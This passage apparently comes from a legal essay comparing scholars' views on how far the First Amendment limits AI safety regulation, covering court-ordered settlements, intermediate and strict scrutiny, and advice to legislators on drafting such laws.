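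Under general laws, the court's order or the settlement also determines much of what a developer must do. The term "public nuisance" gives a developer almost no advance guidance. An order to isolate test systems from the internet would be clear and would barely affect speech, but an order to make models "safe" would have all the problems of a vague statute, without a legislature having debated it. A company under pressure to settle may also accept changes to its chatbot's answers that no court would have imposed.

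### How much room is there for safety law?

Atkinson and colleagues think the First Amendment leaves ample room for alignment requirements. They argue that if outputs are not speech, legislatures can regulate them much as they regulate other products. Even if courts treat models like code, they would apply intermediate scrutiny to rules about function, and governments often win under that test. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 case in which the D.C. Circuit upheld the same federal law that Corley had violated, reasoning that the law targeted what code does. Mark and Scher are more cautious and expect courts to protect some AI development and output, but they also think carefully drafted safety rules would survive.

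Barthold thinks the First Amendment leaves very little room for regulation, at least of what models say. He compares a chatbot under government control to a Soviet library whose books officials can rewrite silently and all at once. He relies mainly on the right to receive information. If that right covers even obscene films kept at home, he argues, it must also cover a chatbot's answers. He expects most current proposals, including bans on AI companions for minors, to fail strict scrutiny, though he accepts that a state can act in some narrow areas.

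The two sides disagree most about rules on conversation. Barthold's argument concerns outputs that people read, so it gives a developer little help in challenging a rule that bars AI agents from stealing passwords. Atkinson and colleagues' argument would make it much easier for the government to ban chatbots from giving suicide instructions, but also from criticizing the governor.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to draft laws on the assumption that courts will protect AI strongly. A state that does so loses little if outputs turn out not to be speech. Ignoring the advice may harm more than the state's own statute because, as Sokhansanj and Arnold warn, a badly designed law can produce a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend.
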